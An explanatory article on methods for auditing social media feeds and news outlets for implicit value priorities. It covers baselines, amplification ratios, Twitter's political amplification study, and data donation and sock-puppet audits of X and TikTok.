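# Auditing recommendation algorithms and news sources for implicit value priorities

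## What an implicit value priority is and where it comes from

Recommendation algorithms and newsrooms both choose what people will see from far more material than anyone could read or watch. Researchers audit both by systematically testing their outputs, usually without access to the code or to the editors' meetings. Some researchers use these audits to study which values take priority when two of them compete for the same space.

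An implicit value priority is a tradeoff between values that an outsider can infer from what a system or outlet selects, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, X (formerly Twitter) might choose between two recent posts from accounts a user follows. One describes neighbours taking turns to drive a sick man to hospital, and the other complains that a court let a shoplifter go. If the app shows the complaint, an observer learns almost nothing, because the author or a photograph could explain the choice. But if the app consistently favours the post about rules over the post about care across millions of such pairs, even when the posts are alike in age, topic and author, that pattern is an implicit priority of rules over care.

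The example draws on *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study that collected the feeds of 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024. Posts from accounts these users followed were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed if they expressed obedience to rules, and less likely if they expressed caring.

A priority also has a size, which can be expressed as an exchange rate, meaning how much of one consideration makes up for a given amount of another in the selection. Suppose a bulletin has room for one disaster, and its editors are equally likely to cover an earthquake that kills 50 people in a neighbouring country and one that kills 2,000 on another continent. The exchange rate is then forty distant deaths to one near death. If a selector ranks items by a score *ax* + *by*, where *x* and *y* are the amounts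 of two considerations, one unit of *x* makes up for *a/b* units of *y*. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reorders users' feeds by the weight they set for each value. With a weight of 1 on tradition and 0.25 on personal security, a post needs a personal security score four times another post's tradition score to rank level with it. Users of this tool choose the rate themselves, whereas an auditor has to infer from the ranking a rate that perhaps nobody chose. The rate also need not be constant, since an editor may react strongly to the first hundred deaths and hardly at all to the tenth hundred.

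An exchange rate describes a selection, so it is a different thing from an editorial policy. A broadcaster can promise to cover the world according to need and still send its crews mostly to nearby capitals. It differs from political bias too, because two newspapers that back opposing parties may discount distant deaths at the same rate. (The two can overlap. Epstein and colleagues found that the values X's feed amplified lay further from Democrats' own values than from Republicans'.)

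A skew can be deliberate or unplanned, and *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of each. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Its staff noticed that agents tended to take the first flight on the screen, so they chose sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights. The company's president told Congress that American had built the system to gain this advantage. On YouTube in 2012, some uploaders discovered that they could earn advertising money by marking videos with sexualised thumbnails as "responses" to popular topical ones. YouTube's recommender could then lead viewers from political news to these videos, though none of its designers had wanted that. Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had studied the effects of this second case.

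### A list of values

An auditor who claims that a selection puts rules ahead of care needs a list of values drawn up independently of that conclusion. Several audits take their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as goals that hold across situations and guide a person's or group's life. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Schwartz began in 1992 with ten values and a questionnaire for 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later version has 19 values in four groups.

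| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, dominance, resources, face (reputation) | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility | Openness to change |

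Schwartz arranged the 19 values on a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and rule conformity, come from similar motives, while values on opposite sides conflict. This structure makes the scheme useful for studying tradeoffs, which is why Jahanbakhsh and colleagues preferred it to a larger catalogue without one. They grant that other systems, such as Moral Foundations Theory, might also work.

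How values are grouped also affects what an auditor sees. Self-enhancement and openness to change are individual values, concerned with outcomes for oneself, while the other two groups concern outcomes for others. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) argued that no feed is neutral and that the signals platforms rely on favour individual values such as enjoyment and stimulation. Later measurements on X only partly support this. Individual values as a whole were amplified slightly more, but conservation, which concerns outcomes for others, got the largest boost of any group, and self-enhancement became less prominent. An audit that only compared individual values with values concerning others would have missed most of this pattern.

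Because values belong to people rather than texts, auditors work with value expression, the degree to which a text expresses a given value, as rated by readers or a model. These ratings are partly subjective. In *Whose Values?*, 1,079 people rated 5,211 posts. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it expressed universal concern and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

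### How a feed comes together

X has published the code of its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow the steps there. X (2026) describes them in the documentation of its May release. A request begins with the user's record: the list of accounts she follows and her recent engagement, the general term for recorded actions such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. The system then gathers candidates from two sources. One is a store of recent posts by the accounts she follows. The other is a search of the whole platform, which represents the user and every post as lists of numbers and retrieves the posts that match her best. The candidates form the inventory, the pool of posts or events from which a feed or newsroom could have chosen. (Auditors often collect only the part that comes from followed accounts, as Epstein and colleagues did.)

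Filters next remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts or with keywords that she has muted. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that she will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocks and reports, and adds up the results. Researchers call this engagement-based ranking. The system then lowers scores when an author appears repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts by strangers. It sorts the posts by score and keeps the top of the list, and a last filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore.

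X released a newer version of the code in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. A blogger read that version with the help of AI and reported in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* that the system narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50 and shows 35 of them. The blogger also counted about sixty predicted actions, up from fifteen. These figures come from an outsider's reading and apply to one release.

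None of the predicted actions is a value, and no line of the code ranks rules above caring. The network scores each post without reference to the others, so it never compares the post about the hospital drivers with the one about the shoplifter. The tradeoff happens when the system sorts the posts by score. X says it has also removed every hand-made rule about which content is relevant and lets the network learn relevance from users' histories.

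### How a newsroom selects

Newsrooms publish nothing comparable, but the stages correspond fairly well. The inventory is everything that happens. Journalists hear of only part of it, through correspondents, news agencies, official statements and, increasingly, witnesses with phones. An editor decides whether to send a reporter, run agency copy or skip the story. Desks then propose stories at a meeting, senior editors choose among them, and someone decides how prominently each will run in the paper or bulletin and whether to send a phone alert. A big story that breaks late can displace several that were ready to run.

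Each of these stages can skew the result. A flood in a province with no correspondent and poor phone coverage may never reach an editor, yet the finished paper looks the same as if the editors had considered and rejected it. A platform can log the candidates it ranked too low to show, but a newsroom has no record of the stories nobody proposed, so researchers have to reconstruct the list from an outside source, such as a disaster database.

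### What a skew can reflect

Suppose an auditor finds that posts about rules take up more of a feed than posts about caring. This could result from the selector's objective, the supply of content, the audience's behaviour, errors in prediction or measurement, or some combination of these.

Supply is the easiest to overlook. If the accounts someone follows post ten complaints for every kindness, a random sample of their posts will be mostly complaints. Auditors account for this by comparing the observed selection with a baseline. A common choice is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts. Amplification is how much more often a kind of content appears than it would under the baseline. On X, supply from followed accounts does not explain the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues report. Those accounts mostly posted in line with their followers' values,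 and the algorithm boosted posts that ran against those values. On YouTube, supply and demand mattered more than many critics had expected. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recall in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that critics suspected recommendations of drawing viewers into extreme channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

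The audience's behaviour matters because engagement-based ranking learns from it. Researchers distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want or value when asked, from revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour is taken to show they want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, which reports a 2023 experiment, illustrates the gap with a reader who gives in to a sensational political opinion piece and enjoys it, then feels that even-handed reporting would have been a better use of her time. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over answers, with good reason, since people do not always answer candidly and may not act on what they say. But behaviour is also ambiguous. Michael Bernstein, senior author of the X study, pointed out in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that people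 engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. In the X data, likes and reposts matched people's stated values well, while replies matched them much less. It is still unknown whether those replies cause the skew, because the study did not test this experimentally.

The objective is what the selector aims for, which on X is a high weighted sum of predicted actions. Changing the weights changes the feed, even if the users and posts stay the same. In practice, the objective is hard to separate from users' behaviour, because the system's objective is to follow that behaviour. Milli and colleagues add that even when a ranked feed is more emotional than the chronological one, users may want it that way, since they can choose whom to follow but can't ask for only the livelier posts from those accounts. They therefore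 also asked their 806 participants, post by post, whether they wanted to see more like it. For political posts, the participants did not prefer the algorithm's selection.

Errors can come from the platform's model or from the auditor's labels. The model can mispredict, and some of the events it predicts are rare. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement events that Epstein and colleagues recorded. If the model overestimates the chance that users will reply to angry posts, the feed will favour those posts even if neither the weights nor users' actual behaviour does. Random labelling mistakes make measured differences between groups smaller than the true ones, an effect called attenuation. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can create a skew where none exists, for example when a labeller treats every mention of a court as support for obeying rules.

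Many mixtures of these four causes fit equally well when the only evidence is a record of what a feed showed. Statisticians call this an identification problem. If the available data cannot single out one explanation even in principle, collecting more of the same kind does not help, and the researcher needs different data or an experiment.

### Where the practice comes from

This field took the word "audit" from research on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed a method to measure racial discrimination in the housing market. In the best-known related method, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and count the replies. Because the researchers assign the names at random, a difference in replies suggests that the name caused it.

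Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 to examine internet platforms in the same spirit. They set out five designs, in which a researcher could read the code, collect what ordinary users see, query the platform with a script, run sock puppets (automated accounts that record what the system shows them), or pay people to act as testers. The second design has since grown into data donation, in which users give researchers a record of what they saw, through an export or a browser extension. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would settle much, since a program's behaviour depends on the data it processes. They also expected American anti-hacking law to make sock puppets impractical in many cases, and they favoured paid testers. Researchers still used sock puppets. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues used them to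 conduct the housing audit online.

Research on news selection is older and developed separately. In 1950 the communication scholar David Manning White published a study of an American newspaper's wire editor, who had spent a week writing down why he rejected agency stories. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed a list of features that help a foreign event become news, including cultural closeness to the audience, the involvement of elite nations and negativity. Their list amounts to a set of priorities, although they did not specify how much of one feature would make up for less of another.

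Auditors of values inherit methods from both traditions, but they don't have the legal standard of comparison that the housing researchers had. Emily's and Lakisha's résumés differ in one respect, which employers may not legally consider. The posts about the sick man and the shoplifter differ in dozens of ways, and no law sets how often a feed should show either. Auditors have to choose the standard themselves, and much of what they find depends on that choice.

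## Choosing what to compare the selection with

If a fifth of the posts in someone's feed concern security, such as burglary warnings and news about border controls, an auditor needs a baseline to judge whether the feed puts security first. The baseline could be the share of such posts among those available, or the share the reader wanted. Two careful auditors who choose different baselines can reach opposite conclusions about the same feed.

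The usual measure is the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = share of the content shown ÷ its share under the baseline

A ratio of 1 means the content appears as often as it would under the baseline. Many researchers subtract 1 and give the result as a percentage, so a ratio of 2.0 becomes +100% and 0.8 becomes −20%.

Suppose that security posts make up 20% of a user's feed. The auditor could compare this with three other figures.

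| Baseline | Security posts under the baseline | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 10% | 2.0 | The feed doubles them |
| All posts on the platform | 25% | 0.8 | The feed plays them down |
| What the user asks for | 5% | 4.0 | The user gets four times too many |

All three verdicts are correct, because each is based on a different comparison. The choice of comparison can even reverse which of two values has priority. Suppose posts about caring make up 15% of the same feed, 20% of posts from followed accounts and 10% of the platform's posts. Security then ranks well ahead of caring when the feed is compared with followed accounts (2.0 to 0.75), but behind it when the feed is compared with the whole platform (0.8 to 1.5).

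A ratio also doesn't show how much content is involved. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used 1,120 sock puppets in November 2024 to compare X's algorithmic "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. Toxic posts had the largest amplification, at +39.2%, compared with +14.2% for political posts. But toxic posts were rare, so their share rose from 3.9% to about 5.4%, while that of political posts rose from 38% to about 43%.

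### Baselines in use

The reverse-chronological feed follows the same simple rule for everyone, and on X an auditor can record it alongside the algorithmic feed for the same account. The comparison also has practical meaning because users can switch between the two feeds. But it doesn't work everywhere. Bundtzen notes in *Suggested for You*, a 2022 policy paper for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that chronological order was never an obvious default on YouTube or TikTok. On X, the For You feed also includes posts by strangers, which the Following feed does not. Morosini and colleagues therefore point out that their ratios capture everything that changes when a user switches feeds, not only the ranking.

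An alternative is to compare the selection with everything the followed accounts published, regardless of when. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) did this for 463 volunteers in a French study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*. A browser extension recorded the volunteers' timelines, and the researchers fetched the followed accounts' posts from Twitter. Three quarters of what the volunteers saw was less than twelve hours old. The researchers pooled two weeks of posts because comparing each session with only the latest posts would have hidden this preference for new material.

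This baseline takes a lot of data. The team had to leave out accounts that only one volunteer followed. These made up 38% of the accounts the average volunteer followed, but supplied under a tenth of the posts from followed accounts that appeared on screen. The baseline also offers no comparison for posts from accounts a volunteer didn't follow, which made up about 37% of the timelines.

Comparing the selection with all posts on the platform would include posts from strangers, and would work on TikTok too. But many of those posts are spam or in languages the user can't read, and outsiders rarely get a complete record. A few people also produce much of the activity. Bundtzen describes research on 52 million Facebook users in which 1% of accounts produced 35% of the interactions observed on popular American pages and groups. A platform-wide share can therefore reflect the most active users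 more than typical ones.

Experimenters sometimes use a random feed for comparison, because every post then has a known chance of appearing. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026) compares two new ranking methods with both a random and an engagement-based feed. The experimenter still has to choose which pool of posts to draw from. If the pool is posts from followed accounts, the random feed is close to a chronological one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models random and chronological feeds in nearly the same way, since over a long enough period the order of posts stops mattering and each followed account gets attention in proportion to how much it posts.

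For newsrooms, researchers can compare coverage with a real-world count that editors don't influence, such as the number of deaths in each disaster. But an auditor who treats little coverage per death as neglect assumes that coverage should be proportional to deaths, and readers may reasonably disagree. For many values, no such count exists. For example, police forces record shoplifting, but no agency records how often people give others a lift to hospital.

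Another outlet can also serve as the baseline. Two newspapers published on the same morning had roughly the same events to choose from, so the supply of events explains little of the difference between them. However, this comparison hides whatever the newspapers have in common. If both give a distant death a fortieth of the space they give a nearby one, the comparison shows no difference in how they treat distance.

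Users' stated values are the only baseline here that depends on what the audience says it wants, and Epstein and colleagues used them in their study of X. People do seem able to say what they want from a feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. They also judged the feed as a whole, for example by its balance of perspectives. A post-by-post questionnaire would miss those judgments.

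Such survey answers are hard to turn into shares. Someone who rates security "very important" has not named a percentage, unlike the user in the worked example, who asked for 5%. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a tool that avoids this problem by letting users set the weights themselves. The resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-based ones.

### Twitter's study of political amplification

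The largest comparison with a chronological feed came from Twitter. When the company introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old chronological timeline to monitor and improve the new one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. All the authors were Twitter employees except one, who was a paid consultant.

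They measured reach, meaning the number of people who encountered at least one tweet from a given set on a given day. An encounter required at least half of the tweet to stay on screen for half a second. The formula was:

amplification = ((treatment users reached + 1) ÷ (4 × control users reached + 4) − 1) × 100%

The 4 in the formula corrects for the larger treatment group, and the added constants keep the result defined when nobody in the control group saw the tweets. Every party can gain at once because the formula uses the number of people who saw the tweets instead of the tweets' share of a feed.

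The ranked timeline amplified every party. The researchers followed 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, the timeline amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out top government officials changed the results little, and governing parties had no consistent advantage over the opposition. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that algorithms favor extremes.

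The result was different for individual politicians. Some gained up to 400% in reach and others lost reach, but there was no significant association between a politician's amplification and party. Both results can hold because audiences overlap. For example, two members of the same party might each reach 100 people under chronological order and 200 under ranking, a gain of 100% each. If their audiences never overlap, the pair also gains 100%. If their chronological audiences are separate but ranking shows both of them to the same 200 people, the pair reaches 200 people either way and gains nothing. The claim that the algorithm favoured the right therefore holds for parties' combined reach, but is little evidence of how the algorithm treated an individual member.

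Huszár and colleagues acknowledged that control users in their experiment still saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had shared, which probably made the measured differences too small. They also acknowledged that Twitter had used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment had changed partly in response to the experiment.

The researchers couldn't say why the right gained more. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, and left the mechanism to later research. In a blog post announcing the study, Twitter called the cause "a significantly more difficult question" and said that further analysis was needed. It argued that "all algorithms amplify" and that this is a problem only if the preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. But the ranking learns from those interactions,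 and comparing the control and treatment groups couldn't separate the two causes, because it measured only the effect of the ranked timeline as a whole.

These figures describe Twitter in 2020, under different owners and with an older algorithm. Later comparisons with the chronological feed point in the same direction. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reanalysed Milli and colleagues' timelines from February 2023 and found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than others, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. In the sock-puppet audit of November 2024, right-leaning posts gained 23.3%, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those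 who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative opinions.

### Is chronological order neutral?

All these studies rely on a feed that treats every post alike, which gives more space to authors who post more often. If someone follows a news agency that posts fifty times a day and a friend who posts once a week, the agency supplies 350 posts for each one from the friend. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) similarly notes that when posts are ordered by recency, new messages quickly displace older ones regardless of quality or relevance.

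The effect is large in practice. In the French study, the most active tenth of followed accounts published more than half of the posts. Ranking reduced the share of accounts that posted more than ten times a day by 21.8%, and it raised the share of those that posted less than 1.4 times a week by 162%. An auditor who takes the volume of posts as the fair standard would say that the algorithm suppresses busy accounts. Someone who thinks each followed account deserves similar attention would say that it corrects an imbalance. (It did not make the feed more equal overall, because it favoured some accounts so strongly that the tenth shown most often took over 70% of the space given to followed accounts.)

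Frequent posters also post different things from other people. Milli and colleagues found that news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological timeline, which is also more susceptible to spam. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an experiment that assigned users to one timeline or the other, news made up 3.26% of tweets in the chronological timeline and 0.94% in the algorithmic one. The chronological timeline also had more extreme news sources, and more that matched the user's own politics. If the busiest accounts mostly report crime, the chronological feed will already be full of security posts, so a ranked feed that favours security could still have a ratio near 1.

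A deeper objection is that platforms influence which accounts users follow. In *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich argue that platforms have done this for years by recommending accounts and by placing some authors near the top of feeds and search results. A chronological feed of followed accounts reflects that influence, so an auditor who subtracts the feed as a baseline treats the platform's influence as the user's own choice.

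Lum and Lazovich illustrated the problem with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests came from the same distribution. In each round, every account posted a number, and the feed showed each user the posts closest to their own, except that a few favoured accounts got an artificial boost. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they were shown. After 50 rounds, they measured amplification over the next five. When the boost stayed constant, they measured no amplification, because the favoured accounts had become as over-represented in users' follow lists as they were in the feed. When the first 50 rounds had no boost, a large boost afterwards gave those accounts about four times their exposure in a chronological feed. When the boost had been strong but then became weak, the favoured accounts appeared to be at a disadvantage. Real people don't follow accounts at random, as Lum and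 Lazovich acknowledge, so the simulation shows that the error can happen, but not how large it is on X.

A baseline can be useful even if it is not neutral. Chronological order is a known rule that does not depend on predictions about the user, and users can change what they see by unfollowing accounts. It is a sound baseline for measuring how today's ranking changes what a person following a given list of accounts sees. Even Lum and Lazovich consider the Twitter study the best example yet of measuring amplification on a real platform. The objection does refute the stronger claim that a kind of content deserves the share it gets in chronological order.

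An auditor can also check how much posting frequency matters by recalculating the baseline, giving each followed account equal weight. If the ratio for security stays near 2, accounts that post often don't explain it. Recalculating can't remove the effect of past recommendations on whom users follow, because nobody knows whom they would have followed without those recommendations.

Popularity also can't determine which baseline to use, because users disagree about which feed they prefer. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) reports that one user of Mastodon, a social network with mostly chronological feeds, liked the chronological order because nobody manipulates it, while another missed having irrelevant posts pushed to the bottom. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026) reports that Americans prefer chronological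 feeds by 46% to 26%, but that the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

Lum and Lazovich prefer to avoid the baseline where possible. For overtly harmful content, they propose counting how many people see it. For unfairness between groups of authors, they propose measuring both how unequal exposure is and how satisfied readers are. Counting views is less useful for auditing values. Posts about security or tradition are not harmful in themselves, so the number of people who saw them means little without a comparison.

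### What an average can hide

Suppose ranking raises the share of posts about tradition by half for one group of users and cuts it by half for another group of the same size. If both groups started with the same share, the average change is zero, and an auditor who reports only the average will conclude that the algorithm doesn't change the share of these posts.

Morosini and colleagues found a similar pattern on X. They gave each of their accounts one of 14 personas, with a political outlook and demographic details based on American survey and census data, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide what to like and whom to follow. Posts from authors with many followers gained 3.4% on average, which was not statistically significant, but they lost 11.0% among left-leaning personas and gained 38.4% among right-leaning ones. Toxic posts gained 80.3% for the left-leaning personas and showed no significant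 change for the right-leaning ones. The researchers fixed each persona's politics before it saw any posts, so the feed could not have influenced the grouping. An auditor who infers real users' politics from their likes can't rule out that influence. The accounts were new and ran just after a presidential election, so the exact figures may not hold for established users.

Real users' feeds can also diverge. Bouchaud and colleagues found that ranking gave politically like-minded accounts about 21% more space in the feeds of left and centre-left volunteers and 22% more in those of far-left volunteers, but 24% less in those of centre-right volunteers. The average, weighted by group size, is about +13%, which has the wrong sign for the centre-right group. The estimate for that group is rough because it included only 33 volunteers.

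Averages are especially misleading when the baseline is what people ask for, because people ask for different things. If half of the users want 40% of their feed to be about tradition, the other half want none, and everyone gets 20%, the overall ratio is 1.0 even though nobody got the feed they wanted. The auditor has to compare each person's feed with that person's request, then average the size of the mismatches so that too much for one user doesn't cancel out too little for another.

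Splitting users into many groups also carries a risk, because some differences will appear by chance. Morosini and colleagues also varied the age, gender and location that their accounts presented to X, and tested 252 combinations of persona, change and type of content. They found 26 effects significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. Joint tests confirmed that the platform responded differently to different personas, but the researchers advised against interpreting any of the 26 effects in isolation.

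## Collecting what a feed or an outlet shows

To calculate an amplification ratio, an auditor needs a record of what the system showed and usually one of what it could have shown. Platforms hold both records but rarely share them, so researchers have found other ways to collect what the system showed.

| Method | What it records | What it misses | Cost | Legal or ethical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
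| Data export | What a real user watched or did, sometimes for months | Items the user passed over | Recruiting people and waiting for their files | Files contain sensitive details about the donor |
| Browser extension | A real user's feed, in order | The phone app | Payments, and repairs whenever the site changes | Captures posts by people who never consented |
| Sock puppets | The feed of an account whose history the auditor controls | How people's own behaviour shapes a feed | Phones, servers and constant maintenance | Usually breaks the platform's terms |
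| Research interface | Public posts, with view and like counts | Who saw each post | Applications and strict quotas | The platform sets the terms and can suspend access |
| Cooperation with the company | Logs of real users, often with random assignment | Whatever the company withholds | Negotiation, often for a single study | Loss of independence |
| News archive | What outlets published or broadcast | Stories nobody ran, and often their placement | Low for text, higher for video | Copyright |

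### Records from real users

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. They can then donate the file to researchers. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), Karnam, Dash and colleagues tested how reliable these files are by having automated accounts log their own browsing and then request their data. TikTok's files matched the logs, while Instagram's and YouTube's had gaps. In a smaller check for *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), three researchers recorded their screens for about ten minutes, and TikTok's export later listed every video they had watched.

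The files differ in what they cover. YouTube provides a watch history for the whole life of the account, TikTok for about six months and Instagram for two weeks at most. TikTok gives a link to each video but no title or author, while Instagram gives the author but no link. YouTube's history mixes videos the system recommended with videos the user searched for, and it leaves out recommendations the user ignored, so it is a better record of what the user chose than of what the system recommended.

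To label the donated videos for values, an auditor has to download them, and by then many have disappeared. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, rechecked videos that TikTok had recommended to one of their accounts around the German election of February 2025. Within weeks, 18% to 23% were unavailable. At the last check, 79% of the non-political videos were still online, but only 54% of the political ones. A late download would make the feed look less political than it was.

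A browser extension avoids this loss by saving posts as they arrive. Epstein and colleagues used one in May 2024 to collect the posts for *Whose Values?*. They recruited 281 American X users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with quotas for age, ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant consented, installed the Chrome extension and opened X. The extension then downloaded up to seven batches of posts from the For You feed and up to nine from the Following feed. It collected 265,442 posts, an average of 207 per person from For You and 776 from Following.

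The task took about seven minutes and paid $15.42 an hour, or roughly $1.80 per person. Payments to participants totaled about $500, or less than a fifth of a cent per post, excluding recruitment fees and the work of building the extension.

The extension fetched the batches itself, so it recorded what X had ready for these people at one moment, including posts they might never have scrolled to. This works well for comparing the two feeds, since both records come from the same person at the same time. It works less well for finding out what people see in an ordinary week, probably much of it on a phone. The French audit by Bouchaud and colleagues recorded what appeared on volunteers' screens as they browsed, but its volunteers were not a representative sample.

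The researchers removed duplicates, posts without text and posts in other languages, which reduced the 265,442 posts to 151,740. They then dropped private posts, deleted posts and replies whose original post was not in the feed, leaving 142,652. An automated filter removed over a third of these as hard to understand out of context, and another 1,937 as unsuitable for the people who would label them. From the remaining 87,446, the researchers drew 5,227 posts for labelling, oversampling those that seemed to express rare values. This makes the final sample useful for testing labels, but not for estimating how common each value is on X.

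The 6,025 private posts show an ethical problem with extensions. The participants had agreed to share their feeds, but the people who wrote those posts had restricted them to approved followers and had not consented to their collection. Platforms have also cited privacy when acting against such tools. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements from volunteers.

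### A sock-puppet audit of TikTok

An auditor using a sock puppet controls what the platform learns about the account, whereas real users have years of history that the auditor can't see or change. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* to test whether TikTok treated new Democratic and Republican accounts alike.

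Each week from 30 April to 4 November 2024, the researchers created 21 accounts, each on its own phone and with a stated age between 22 and 24. Software gave each phone a false location in New York, Texas or Georgia and routed its traffic through a matching server. In each state, three accounts received Democratic training and three received Republican training, and three more accounts in Georgia received no training.

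To train an account, the researchers had it watch up to 400 videos in one day from channels that supported one party. They had matched these channels with channels supporting the other party by followers and likes. The account then spent six days on the For You page, watching whatever TikTok recommended. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, that the accounts watched ten videos at a time and paused for an hour between batches to avoid detection.

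*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes how the team reset every phone each week and lost weeks of data when the Texas phones went offline in the summer. Two Republican training channels disappeared partway through. Of 567 attempted runs, 323 were usable. The researchers had planned to continue after the election, but had to stop on 11 November because TikTok tightened its bot detection.

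The accounts received 284,093 recommendations. Three language models classified each video's politics from its transcript, and the researchers used the majority label. Only about a quarter of the recommendations had English transcripts, though the researchers found a similar partisan mix in a sample of videos without them.

Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. These appear to be percentage-point differences, since the second gap is much larger in relative terms. Most of the second gap came from videos attacking the account's own side. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. Videos supporting the other side were about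 equally rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

The baseline here is the account with the opposite training, not a chronological feed or the supply of videos. This comparison assumes that a fair system would treat the two accounts as mirror images. But if TikTok users had posted far more anti-Democratic videos than anti-Republican ones, a system with no preference for either party could have produced the same result.

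The researchers tested several explanations of this kind, including that Republican videos were more popular. They built 48 models that drew videos at random, with the odds depending on measures such as likes, comments, plays, shares or the channel's followers, and with different adjustments for a video's age. In the real recommendations, the share of Republican-aligned videos was about 20 percentage points higher than the Democratic share. None of the models produced a Republican lead close to that size, and most predicted a Democratic lead.

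Another possibility was that Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans do with Democratic ones, leading TikTok to recommend Republican videos to Democrats more than the reverse. If so, Republican videos should attract more comments from the other side. In the sample they attracted slightly fewer, 10.3% against 13.4% for Democratic videos, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test is also indirect, because most people who watch a video never comment on it.

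The remaining worry was a signal that TikTok records but outsiders can't see. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that Republican videos would have to outperform Democratic ones on such a signal 9.4 times as strongly as they did on comments, likes, plays and shares combined, which they considered unlikely. Their argument is reasonable if the hidden signal behaves like the visible ones. But how long people watch before swiping away might follow a different pattern from likes, and the researchers had no data on it.

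Eight of the twelve Democratic channels used in training belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may group accounts by the communities they resemble, and viewers of independent creators may be a more partisan community than viewers of officials. Matching the channels by popularity doesn't rule out this explanation. In the published version, Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the cause was the algorithm's rules, the supply of content or something else. The audit is strong evidence that new accounts trained in these two ways got unequal feeds, but much weaker evidence that TikTok favoured a party.

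### Why a scripted account may get a feed that nobody else gets

A recommender responds to everything an account has done, and what it shows affects what the account does next, so small differences in behaviour can build up. If an account can like a post, follow its author, open its replies or ignore it, there are 4<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible sequences of actions after 50 posts. A script follows only one of these sequences, and it may be one that no person would follow.

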